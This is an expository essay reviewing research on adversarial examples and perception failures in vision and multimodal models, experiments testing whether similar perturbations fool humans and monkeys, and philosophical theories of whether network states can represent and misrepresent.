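Chatbots can answer questions about relations directly. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 sets of four similar questions that most people find easy, with pictures in 58% of them, and put every question to 18 models six times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Across all the models, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

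The 73% is approximate. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, assigned a cause to each question that a model had failed after reading one of the wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labelling and got 72%, but people only spot-checked the labels. The share also depends on the mix of questions, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model got wrong. Because the 73% covers only failures, it does not mean that models misread most pictures. In 90% of the vision sets, GPT-6.2 Astra answered all four questions correctly on all four tries.

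Varying how long a model reasons gives stronger evidence that the trouble lies in perception. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of sets it answered correctly on every try from 55% to 98% in mathematics and symbol handling, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. On the first questions of the sets, people were most accurate in vision, and mathematics was among their weakest areas, whereas the models were best in mathematics and worst in vision. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) likewise attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to visual perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

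How well models handle relations depends heavily on the task. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about which objects were closer or further left, and people correctly answered 87.2%, though on a different subset of questions. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) included tasks such as counting the separate regions in a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and three people averaged 96.1%, though stronger models have appeared since.

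A wrong answer also does not show which part of a model failed. *HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a picture of a person whose head faces the viewer but whose eyes look to the left. GPT-6 Astra and three other models answered that the person was looking at the viewer. The vision encoder may have missed the direction of the eyes, or it may have encoded it while the language model relied on the direction of the head. *HumanSightBench* warns that wrong answers on its questions do not establish perception as the cause.

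### Robustness without arrangement, and arrangement without robustness

Adversarial training stops a network from relying on patterns too faint to see, so it might make the network encode the visible structure of objects instead. Salvatore and colleagues generated a few recognisable animals from their most robust networks, which is some evidence that it does.

Doshi and colleagues' results on anagrams suggest that networks can come to prefer shape without becoming more sensitive to how the parts of an image are arranged. Convolutional networks trained against stronger attacks preferred shape more than those trained against weaker ones, but scored about the same on the anagrams. Training on repainted images also made networks prefer shape much more strongly, with little or no effect on their anagram scores.

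A plausible reason is that an adversarial budget limits how much each pixel changes, not how large an area a feature covers. The curve of a dog's ear is easy to see and survives a change of 8/255 per pixel. If the curve predicts the label well enough by itself, a network can classify the image correctly under attack without using the ear's position on the animal. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier with no adversarial examples is an extreme case, since its images have no parts to arrange. But the networks in Doshi and colleagues' comparison were all convolutional, so the effect of adversarial training on a network like SigLIP remains unknown.

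Researchers have also used adversarial errors to argue that networks don't use shape. Baker and colleagues reasoned in their introduction that a tiny perturbation leaves an object's global shape unchanged, so a network that relabels the object is probably not using global shape. But they also note there that a network may capture shape even though other information overrides it, which they call the latency problem.

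Suppose a network adds up evidence from texture and from the arrangement of parts. For a picture of a panda, arrangement puts "panda" 3 points ahead of "gibbon" and texture adds another 2. A perturbation that changes the texture evidence from +2 to −6 puts "gibbon" 3 points ahead, which softmax turns into 95% confidence if these are the only two labels. The network now mislabels the picture, even though it still encodes how the panda's parts fit together and still counts this as 3 points of evidence for "panda".

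Networks that encode arrangement seem to be vulnerable in practice. Malik and colleagues found that strong attacks defeated a chatbot with a standard CLIP encoder, which learns from images and text much as SigLIP does. But Doshi and colleagues found that networks with higher anagram scores coped better with random noise, with a correlation of 0.81. Ford and colleagues linked errors in noise to nearby adversarial examples, so such networks may be somewhat harder to fool. A more direct test would be to attack SigLIP on the anagrams and check whether its late layers still group the wolves together after the label has changed.

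## Whether people and animals are fooled by the same images

A network can mislabel a panda while still encoding how the animal's parts fit together, so the error alone does not show what the network fails to represent. Human vision offers another way to test whether such errors imply a missing representation, because people clearly do represent pandas. If small, deliberately chosen changes to a picture could also make people see the wrong animal, such errors would not show that a system lacks representations. If people were not fooled, the errors would at least point to a difference between human and machine vision.

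The correct label for an image is the one people give it, so experiments on people need another standard for error, such as the answer people give when they have more time.

### A glimpse of a cat

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of high-contrast patterns. Participants pressed one of two buttons to say whether each picture showed a cat or a dog, a spider or a snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the pair being tested. The perturbations changed each colour value by up to 32 on a 255-step scale. People could notice changes of that size, but with unlimited time they generally still saw the original object.

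To suit the attack to human eyes, the researchers designed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once and gave each network a first layer that blurs the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. As a control, they turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the image. The upright perturbations fooled two other networks 57–89% of the time, while the inverted ones changed those networks' labels on fewer than 1.5% of images.

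Elsayed and colleagues found that 29 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs were less accurate on attacked pictures than on ordinary ones, and 22 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on control pictures. Across all three pairs of categories, people did worse on the attacked pictures than on the controls in 61 of 91 cases. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They chose the attacker's target more than half the time for all three pairs, so the perturbations did more than make pictures harder to see.

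All of that team later joined a larger one. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) appear to report the same data, since the numbers of participants match. They estimate that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. They also gave 50 people unlimited time to sort cats and dogs, and the error rate was still 13.5% with the attack, compared with 8.9% without it. They concede that perturbations this large may cover parts of the picture that people need, which could explain some of the original effect.

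### Which omelette looks more like a cat

Veerabadran and colleagues then ran experiments with smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 steps, and no time limit. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same picture side by side, such as an omelette with one copy perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials people were asked which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their choices depended on the question, so they can't just have been picking the more distorted copy.

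People chose the copy that the attack favoured about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, averaged over all sizes of perturbation. With changes of at most 2 steps, they chose it on 52% of trials. A network not used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. If choosers follow the perturbation on some trials and guess at random on the rest, these rates would mean that people followed it on 4% of trials and the network on 71%.

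The 52% is reliably above chance, which shows that the perturbation contains something related to cats that human vision can also detect. It does not mean that people saw a cat, because they made few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single pictures, even with changes of 16 steps. The above-chance result fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that many perturbations add predictive features, and it is hard to explain if perturbations exploit only the quirks of one network.

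People may be responding partly to altered outlines. They chose perturbations from a transformer more often than those from a convolutional network, and the transformer's followed the edges in the picture more closely. But the strength of the edges correlated only weakly (0.16) with which picture people chose.

### Making people see another animal

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks affect people far more strongly. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to pick one of nine animal categories. All the perturbations came from versions of ResNet-50, and the study focused on those with an L2 norm of at most 30.

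Perturbations limited to size 30, generated using a network trained against L2 attacks of size 3, led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbations were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. Perturbations from an ordinarily trained network had almost no effect, and blending in a photograph of the target animal within the same limit had almost none either. Results changed little across viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

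Gaziv and colleagues compared people with a second robust network, trained separately from the one that produced the perturbations. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as the second network's. The gap between people and a second network was far wider when the perturbations came from ordinary networks.

It is less clear that the participants made errors. A change with an L2 norm of 30 typically shifts each colour value by about 20 steps. Tramèr and colleagues needed a norm of only 19 to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, which made "pineapple" the correct answer. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed at two categories at once, they could see recognisable features of both in the pictures. A participant who answered "crab" may therefore have been reading the altered picture correctly. To show that such answers were errors, the researchers would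 need to find that people see the original animal again after a longer look.

The experiment shows that the direction of a change matters to people as well as its size. Random noise with a norm of up to 30 has little effect on which object people see, but changes of the same size found with a robust network's gradient can make people see one animal as another. The networks that find such changes must use some of the same features as people.

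A robust network can share some features with people without seeing as they do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes this point in its title, and *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that robust networks still make different errors from people. It also cites work in which training networks to match activity in monkeys' visual cortex made them more robust and made their behaviour more like people's.

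People also differ from one another, so an altered image may have no single human answer. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated 20,000 digit-like images near the boundaries between networks' classes and asked 400 people which numeral each one showed. After excluding 154 people who failed attention checks, it used the remaining 116,715 answers to build a dataset of images that people read differently. A network that disagrees with one person about such an image may agree with another person.

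### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Researchers can measure how neurons respond instead of asking for a label. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds.

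Nobody can compute the gradient of a neuron's response to an image, so the researchers fitted a robust network to the neural recordings and made adversarial images for the network instead. They showed these images to the monkey, used its neural responses to improve the network, and repeated this over six days. To compare recording sites with artificial units, they divided the change in a site's response by its normal variation from one photograph to another.

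By this measure, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in the last layer before the scores of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in the same layer of two adversarially trained networks. On average, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.0 was enough to make a site respond to a picture from its least preferred category as strongly as to its preferred pictures. With a norm of 10, responses reached 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred category, and the altered pictures usually looked nothing like that category.

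Perturbations with a norm of 1 also changed the responses measurably. When 50 people compared these perturbed pictures with the originals, they correctly judged whether the two were identical 51% of the time (guessing gives 50%).

Guo and colleagues suggest that either primate vision is less robust than it seems, or the brain corrects the errors by combining signals from many neurons or at a later stage. The second explanation seems more likely for these attacks. Each perturbation was designed to change one site, but recognising an animal draws on many neurons, and a change that affects one neuron need not push the others towards the same wrong answer. The researchers did not test whether the monkey misjudged any of the pictures, and 21 sites in one animal are a small sample.

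According to Veerabadran and colleagues, a team led by Yuan (2020) fitted a network to face-selective neurons and altered images towards a target category, such as a human face towards a monkey's. Both monkeys and people shifted their answers as predicted. However, the changes had L2 norms of 21 to 43, so they were plainly visible.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that the gradients of robust networks match the brain's, but those of standard networks do not. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) extends the approach from single sites to populations of neurons, which are a better guide to what an animal sees.

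### Pictures and sounds that only networks recognise

Adversarial examples test whether people are sensitive to the same image changes as a network. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also ignore the differences that networks ignore. Metamers are physically different stimuli that an observer can't tell apart, such as a mixture of red and green light that can look the same as pure yellow light. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a given photograph.

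To make a metamer, the researchers started from random noise and used the gradient to adjust it until it produced matching activity to the original image in the chosen layer. Each later layer depends only on the layers before it, so the rest of the network responds almost identically to both images and gives them the same label. If people ignored the same differences between the images, they would recognise the object in the metamer too.

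About 20 people in each experiment sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised the object less often when the image had been matched at a later layer. For the last layers, their accuracy was close to chance, about 6%, and many of the images looked like noise. Experiments with speech gave the same result. Participants heard a two-second clip and named the word in the middle, choosing from 793 possibilities. Clips matched at late layers of a speech network sounded like noise to them, although the network still gave the right word.

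Networks trained without labels had the same problem, and so did networks trained on repainted images to prefer shape over texture. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, but still not as easy as natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how robust a network was and how well people recognised its metamers. Whether a network resists small perturbations is therefore partly separate from whether it ignores the same things as people.

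Other networks often failed to recognise these metamers too, and their failures predicted people's well. This suggests that many of the differences a network ignores are specific to that network, and that it doesn't need to ignore them to recognise objects.

These results are harder to dismiss than the panda example, because people can see the whole metamer and still recognize nothing in it. But researchers can't run the reverse experiment, which would require reading the full state of a person's visual cortex and searching for strange images that reproduce it. People's late visual states may also have metamers that look nothing like the original object, at least to a network.

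### Guessing the machine's label

People can often tell a network's label from a random one, for at least some images that look meaningless. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, used 48 of the images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved, such as an orange-yellow blob that AlexNet labelled "bagel". They told 200 people that a machine had labelled the images and asked them to choose between the machine's label and a random one. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time. Further experiments, most also with 200 people, used other tasks and images.

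Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, because raw agreement also depends on attention, motivation and the time spent on each image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this share is a poor measure of how strongly people agree. With 48 images and 48 labels, guessing yields one match on average, so people with two matches counted as above chance, and so did half of those with one. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. The table compares the two measures.

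| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evolved images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved images, guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved images, "What is this?" with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
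| Match a label to one of eight images of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits, choose any numeral except the original | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

Each of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels agreed with the network on fewer than half the images. A few images accounted for much of the agreement, and some of these looked like the object in the network's label, such as a chain-link fence. On 21 of the 48 images, people agreed with the network no more often than they would by chance.

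Dujmović and colleagues then ran new experiments to test how people were choosing. One image showed a fluorescent orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano" with over 99% confidence. People chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which fit an orange curve. On ten such images, they agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A second group, who saw the same images with random alternatives, agreed 49.8% of the time. In another experiment, agreement could fall from well above chance to below it when each image was replaced with a different one evolved for the same label.

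The researchers chose the competing labels by hand to make the task hard. The comparison still seems fair, because people could easily tell a photograph of a volcano from a lighter or a table lamp. People and networks evidently respond to some of the same colours and shapes, but people use these to narrow the choice to a group of objects, while the network picks one label out of a thousand.

The evolved images have no right label, so a person who agrees with the network about them is not making a mistake. The perturbed digits are closer to adversarial examples. People chose the network's label for them only about five percentage points more often than chance, even after the experimenters had ruled out the original numeral as an answer.

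### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers often misread such differences because they confuse what a system does with what it knows. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction between performance and competence. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made an error of performance but still knows how to conjugate "swim". Similarly, babies clumsily drop their toys, but they know something about gravity, because they stare longer at an object that floats without support.

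Firestone proposes three ways to make a comparison between people and machines fair:

- Give machines human limits. Elsayed and colleagues did this by adding the blurring layer, so that the attack could use only changes that a human eye can register.
- Give people machine limits. Zhou and Firestone did this by making people choose from a fixed list of labels, as a classifier must.
- Fit the task to each system. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but fail abruptly if the patch shrinks slightly. Networks seemed to lack this sharp drop until researchers tested them on patches chosen for networks instead of people.

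In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) applied the same reasoning to hearing. They studied adversarial speech, noise-like recordings that speech-recognition software transcribes as commands but that people reportedly hear as meaningless. Listeners who couldn't write down the words could often distinguish the recordings from closely matched sounds without speech. They could also often finish a familiar phrase or solve a simple sum posed in adversarial speech. Finishing a phrase is stronger evidence than choosing between two labels, because it requires understanding some of the words.

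A critic can object that the distinction excuses any failure. Whenever a network errs, its defender can blame some limit on its performance and claim that it has the knowledge it seems to lack. This defence is worth taking seriously only if the defender also predicts that the failure will disappear when the limit is removed.

Firestone describes a case where that prediction fails. Researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. In one version of the task, people needed six examples, but the best network was still at chance after a million. The shapes were easy to see and there were only two possible answers, so poor eyesight and missing labels can't explain the difference. Firestone accepts that people and those networks really differ in competence here.

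The same test works for the panda. The perturbation is too faint for people to see, but Elsayed and colleagues note that people find no meaningful structure in it even when it is magnified enough to be visible. Weak eyesight therefore does not explain why people still see a panda rather than a gibbon.

Adding limits can also create agreement without shared knowledge. Two people who know nothing about an image will agree half the time if they have only two labels, and more often if both go by its colour. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a test that gives people a "Cannot tell" button beside the ten class labels, so that researchers can separate recognition from lucky guesses. The test also includes unaltered images and images with random noise, without telling participants which kind they are seeing.

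### Attacking a brain without its gradients

An attacker can compute exactly how a network's output changes with every pixel but cannot do this for a brain. This is the largest inequality between the two, and none of Firestone's conditions removes it. Every attack on people or monkeys described above used a network as a stand-in for the brain.

Networks can also look robust when they are tested only on perturbations made for another network. The smallest perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues made for one digit classifier rarely fooled a second, although a direct attack on the second could fool it on every digit. Experiments on people therefore give only an upper limit on human robustness, just as attacks on a network give an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

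Better stand-in models have already produced stronger attacks. When Guo and colleagues fitted their model to 100,000 samples instead of 20,000, a perturbation with a norm of 1 had 2.7 times as much effect on the sites. Gaziv and colleagues' attack had almost no effect on people when they used an ordinary network, but it changed most of people's answers when they used a robust one.

A fairer comparison is between people and a network whose gradients the attacker also can't use. The 52% and 85.3% in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiment come from such a comparison, and the gap is still large. That gap probably overstates the difference between people and networks, because the second network resembled the networks used for the attack much more than a brain does.

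Veerabadran and colleagues also point out that the geometric argument of Ford and colleagues applies to any classifier, including a person. Suppose we make copies of a photograph by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a person who always gives the same answer to the same picture mislabels 1% of them. The theorem implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within an L2 distance of 2.33 × 0.3 = 0.7 of a picture that this person mislabels. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, that distance is less than half of one 8-bit step per colour value. The result applies to the noisy copies, not the clean photograph, but it suggests that people too may have errors that only an attacker with the right gradient could find.

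Brains may still be harder to attack than networks, even for an attacker who knows exactly how they work. Veerabadran and colleagues list several possible reasons, including richer experience, the many tasks that vision serves, and connections that carry signals back to earlier stages. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a longer look may help people resist attacks because it gives these feedback connections time to work. They add that their result could also mean that people remain vulnerable with unlimited time, but attacks made on networks without feedback no longer transfer to them.

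People sometimes make the same mistake as a network, as in the small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, but the images in that study had changed so much that their original labels no longer fitted. Nobody has yet made people mistake a panda for a gibbon with a change too faint to notice, but nobody has been able to try the method that works on networks. Anyone who treats such errors as proof of missing representations can't just assume that human vision is free of them.

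## What it takes for a network to represent, and to misrepresent

Calling the label "gibbon" an error assumes that something in the network can be right or wrong about the picture. A thermometer that reads 10 degrees in a warm room is wrong about the temperature, but a stone that warms up in the sun is neither right nor wrong about the weather. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, notes that to misrepresent something is still to represent it, only badly. Anyone who uses the panda example to argue that a network represents nothing therefore has to explain what the network got wrong.

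One of a network's outputs means "gibbon" because people gave it that name, much as "%" means percent because people use it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* calls this derived meaning. A wrong label doesn't show that the network itself represents anything, since a jar of salt can be labeled "sugar" even though the jar represents nothing. It is harder to say whether any state inside the network has a meaning that doesn't depend on how people read it.

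### The disjunction problem

Suppose one pattern of activity inside the network usually goes with pandas and another with gibbons. The simplest theory of meaning is that a state means whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed that, under this theory, a state can never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper and takes it for a cat. The paper has caused the person's "cat" state, so under the theory that state means "cat or crumpled paper" and is correct. Any other mistake would count as correct for the same reason. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

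The panda state could mean "panda", "panda-like texture" or "whatever activates this state", and the gibbon state could mean "gibbon", "gibbon-like texture" or "whatever activates this state". When a perturbation activates the gibbon state, whether that state misrepresents the image depends on what the state means and how the perturbation works.

| What the gibbon state means | The perturbation adds a faint texture typical of gibbon photographs | The perturbation only causes crosstalk between features |
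| --- | --- | --- |
| "gibbon" | wrong | wrong |
| "gibbon-like texture" | right | wrong |
| "whatever sets it off" | right | right |

An obvious repair is to count only causes that operate under normal conditions. A fox in poor light may activate someone's "dog" state, but in good light only dogs do. This helps less with the altered panda, which is sharp, well lit and in full view. One could define normal pictures as those nobody has attacked, but gibbons and gibbon-like textures occur together in those pictures, so we still could not tell whether the network's "gibbon" state represents the animals or the textures.

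### Dretske: what a state has the function of indicating

Fred Dretske, another philosopher, began with a strict notion of indication. One thing indicates another if, given the background conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door as long as only people ring doorbells. If squirrels began ringing them because people had started making them out of nuts, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor.

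Indication in this sense can't be false, so Dretske used the idea of function to explain misrepresentation. On his account, a state represents what it has acquired the function of indicating, through natural selection or learning, and it can later fail to perform that function. Training could give a network's states such functions. If training gave the gibbon state the function of indicating gibbons, that state misrepresents the altered panda as a gibbon.

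But training may have recruited the gibbon state to indicate something else. Dretske illustrated the difficulty with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer them towards magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can draw them upwards to their death. The magnets then misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. The gibbon state raises the same problem, since training may have selected it for indicating gibbons by way of indicating a texture.

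In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature's state is definitely about a thing only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect that thing. The state could then not mean a fixed list of more immediate signs, such as textures, because the creature could always learn another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is fixed after all. The same objection applies to an image classifier whose weights stay fixed after training. Dretske later stopped requiring learning for a state to have content at all, which again leaves it unclear whether a state means "gibbon" or "gibbon-like texture".

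The strict notion of indication also implies that a network's gibbon state never indicated gibbons, because the state is sometimes active for other animals during training. A looser notion that allows imperfect correlation would avoid this problem, but textures also correlate with the state, perhaps more closely than gibbons do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that a state's content depends on both what produces it and what the system is set up to do with it.

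### Shea: what explains success

Shea (2018) makes that use central in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. The theory starts from a system's task functions. These are outcomes that the system reaches reliably in varied circumstances and that have been stabilised by evolution, learning, the organism's survival or deliberate design. A state's content is the condition whose correlation with that state most directly helps to explain how the system achieves these outcomes. The theory then explains the system's successes by correct representation and its failures by misrepresentation.

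Shea's simplest example is a machine that rolls along a line to a power source. One register tracks the machine's position. The machine compares the register's value with a stored value for the power source's position and adjusts the speed of its wheels until the difference is zero. If noise puts a wrong value in the register, the machine stops in the wrong place because the register misrepresents its position.

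To find the content in practice, we can ask which correlation would most increase the machine's success if it were stronger. Suppose the register matches the position 95% of the time. Raising this to 100% would make the machine reach its power source more often. A closer match with the light's brightness, which only roughly follows position, would help less. Shea also excludes artificial conditions, such as "at this position and with no noise anywhere in the machine", because they make poor causal explanations.

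Training gives artificial networks task functions, because it replaces weights that produce wrong answers and keeps those that produce right ones. Shea discusses ALCOVE, a small network that learns to sort objects into two boxes. Its input units respond to features such as size and brightness, and each unit in the middle layer responds to one object. A middle unit's activity also correlates with the object's category and with the box the object will go into, but Shea takes the unit to represent the particular object, because this best explains how the network gets from features to a box.

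By the same reasoning, when a classifier labels the panda a gibbon, some of its parts may misrepresent the picture while others represent it correctly. The network's task is to label pictures correctly, and its final gibbon state would serve that task better if it correlated more closely with the presence of gibbons. A closer correlation with gibbon-like textures would help less, since such textures can occur without a gibbon. The final state therefore means "gibbon" and misrepresents the panda. If an earlier unit responds to a texture found in several animals, and later layers use it to recognise all of them, the unit represents the texture. If the perturbation adds that texture to the picture, the unit is correct, and the error arises in later layers that treat the texture as decisive. If crosstalk activates the unit instead, the unit also misrepresents the picture.

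This account seems the more useful of the two, because it lets us locate the error within the network. But it leaves some doubt about what the final state represents. Shea recommends judging success in the circumstances in which learning took place, and the training photographs rarely show the animal without the texture or the texture without the animal. If they never did, tracking gibbons better would have brought no extra success. The network also only labels image files, so its states might at most be about pictures that people would call gibbons.

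On both accounts, whether a system can misrepresent depends on its history. Shea imagines an earthquake that happens to assemble a copy of the rolling machine in a workshop. At first the copy can't succeed or fail, because nothing has yet stabilised what it does. Similarly, a tiny perturbation can change the output of an untrained network with random weights, but this is not a misrepresentation, because the network's states have no function.

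### Two tests for a concept

Freiesleben offers a more practical definition that does not try to settle what states ultimately mean. A part of a network represents a learned concept if it passes two tests:

- Coactivation: the part becomes active when the network receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or changing the part removes or changes the concept's role in the network's predictions.

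Many claims about single units do badly on these tests. Network dissection takes the region of a picture that activates a unit and the region where people see a concept, and divides the area where they overlap by the total area they cover. A unit counts as detecting the concept if the result is above 4%, and even the best examples presented reach only about 30%. By this standard, up to 37 units in a ResNet respond to aeroplanes. In a follow-up study, removing units linked to a class lowered accuracy on that class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably do not store human concepts in single units, but may spread them over many.

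Another method looks for a direction in the activity of a whole layer. Researchers collect pictures that show a concept and pictures that do not, find the direction that best separates the two groups, and check whether moving the layer's activity along it changes the network's label. They have used this method to show, for example, that a classifier uses red to recognise fire engines. The method combines both tests but still has the disjunction problem. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the pictures, the direction found for "basketball" may stand for "orange".

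Freiesleben's view that networks learn both human and non-human concepts rests on two kinds of evidence. First, researchers can reuse parts of a trained network for a new task with little extra data, so the network must have learned something more general than accidents of its training set. Second, Freiesleben argues that adversarial examples would be impossible if networks had learned all and only human concepts. That claim is too strong, because a network that packs ears, wheels, leaves, windows and beaks into two dimensions uses only human concepts, and an attacker can still exploit their overlap. The experiments with shifted labels are better evidence for non-human concepts, because crosstalk between overlapping concepts does not easily explain them.

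### Two senses of "representation"

Duede argues that much of the confusion comes from using "representation" in two senses. In the functional sense, common in neuroscience and AI research, a representation is an internal state that affects behaviour or helps a system reach a goal. Networks obviously have representations of this kind. In the relational sense, which philosophers apply to scientific models, a representation corresponds to the thing it models, and the question is how much of the detail corresponds.

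In a regression that predicts weight from height, each variable stands for something measurable. At the other extreme, physicists have simulated fluids with particles that hop between points on a grid, which reproduces the overall flow even though a real fluid has no grid. Duede places deep networks near this highly idealised end. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but nobody is entitled to assume that the layers in between do. If a map of the pixels that mattered most to a network's classification highlights an eagle's beak and white head, this doesn't show that the network has learned "beak" and "white head". Duede counts adversarial examples as strong evidence against that inference.

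Caution about such maps is justified, but the errors give little further reason for it. A regression can also predict very badly for an unusual person while its height variable still stands for height. Duede is doubtful mainly because nobody can see directly what the middle layers correspond to, and experiments on those layers can reduce that doubt. A successful experiment would also connect the two senses by finding a state that both corresponds to something in the picture and affects the label.

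### The argument from error

Critics who infer from the panda example that a network doesn't represent the animal need something like the following argument:

1. The perturbation changes nothing that bears on whether the picture shows a panda.
2. A network that represented the panda would therefore still label the picture "panda", but this one labels it "gibbon".
3. If the network does not represent the panda in the altered picture, it does not represent the panda in the original either.
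4. So the network does not represent pandas.

An adversarial perturbation changes nothing relevant that people can see, but it may reverse thousands of faint patterns that ordinarily predict the label. The critic can reasonably reply that a visible panda should outweigh any number of faint patterns. That objection is about how the network weights the evidence, though, and a network can represent the panda and still weight the evidence badly.

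Texture can influence a network's label more than an intact representation of the animal's shape does. The second step overlooks this because it assumes that anything the network represents will decide its label. For the step to hold, the critic would have to show that no intact representation of the shape remains after the attack.

If either Dretske or Shea is broadly right, a network's error on an altered picture does not show that it failed to represent the original. On their theories, a state gets its content from the conditions under which it acquired its function. It keeps that content when it fails under other conditions, which is why the failure counts as misrepresentation. For example, someone who mistakes crumpled paper for a cat can still represent cats.

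A more cautious critic could compare possible contents instead of claiming that one error disproves representation. If "panda-like texture" explains a network's successes and failures better than "panda" does, we should prefer it. This is a better argument, and experiments that put texture and shape in conflict support it for some networks. But the argument requires evidence from a wide range of altered pictures, not just a perturbed panda.

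Fit can't be the only standard either. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) consider a network that almost always computes whether two objects are the same but gives the wrong answer for one pair. It seems natural to call this a misrepresentation, but the network's behaviour is perfectly described by a slightly different function, "same, or this particular pair". To count the answer as an error, we have to prefer a description that fits less well. They suggest two reasons for doing so. The simpler description may predict more in new cases, or a larger system may treat the odd answer as an error and correct it.

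### Reading a state and changing it

Geiger and colleagues adopt three criteria that Harding drew from the philosophical literature. A state represents a property in a given task if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the state could misrepresent the property. Researchers disagree about the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, whereas *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it as a condition that any good theory of content must meet rather than one that determines a state's content. Researchers can test the first two criteria directly by reading a state and then changing it.

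The clearest case that Atticus Geiger and colleagues discuss is a network that solves a task from animal psychology. It receives two pairs of objects and has to determine whether the relation within the first pair, same or different, matches the relation within the second. People and chimpanzees can do this, but other primates have not managed it. One way to solve the task is to classify each pair as same or different, then compare the results. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, Geiger and co-workers trained a network that generalised to new objects, then looked for these intermediate results inside it.

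To test whether a network's internal states represent something, researchers can copy a state from a run on one input and insert it while the network processes another. In one case, the network saw two pairs of items and had to answer yes if the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Suppose the items match in the first pair but not in the second, so the right answer is no. If researchers insert the state for the second pair from an input in which that pair did match, a network that uses this judgement should answer yes, because the inserted state misrepresents the second pair. The researchers found no group of individual neurons that played this role, but they found states that did after rotating the axes along which they described a layer's activity. When they tested these states, the network behaved as if it were judging each pair and comparing the results.

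This is better evidence of representation than accuracy alone, because the states have the predicted effects when researchers change them. The evidence is limited, though, because the network received each object as a ready-made list of numbers and never had to find one among pixels. The method also depends on how freely researchers may redescribe a layer. A rotation is a modest change, but if they could use any transformation, they might find almost any procedure in almost any network.

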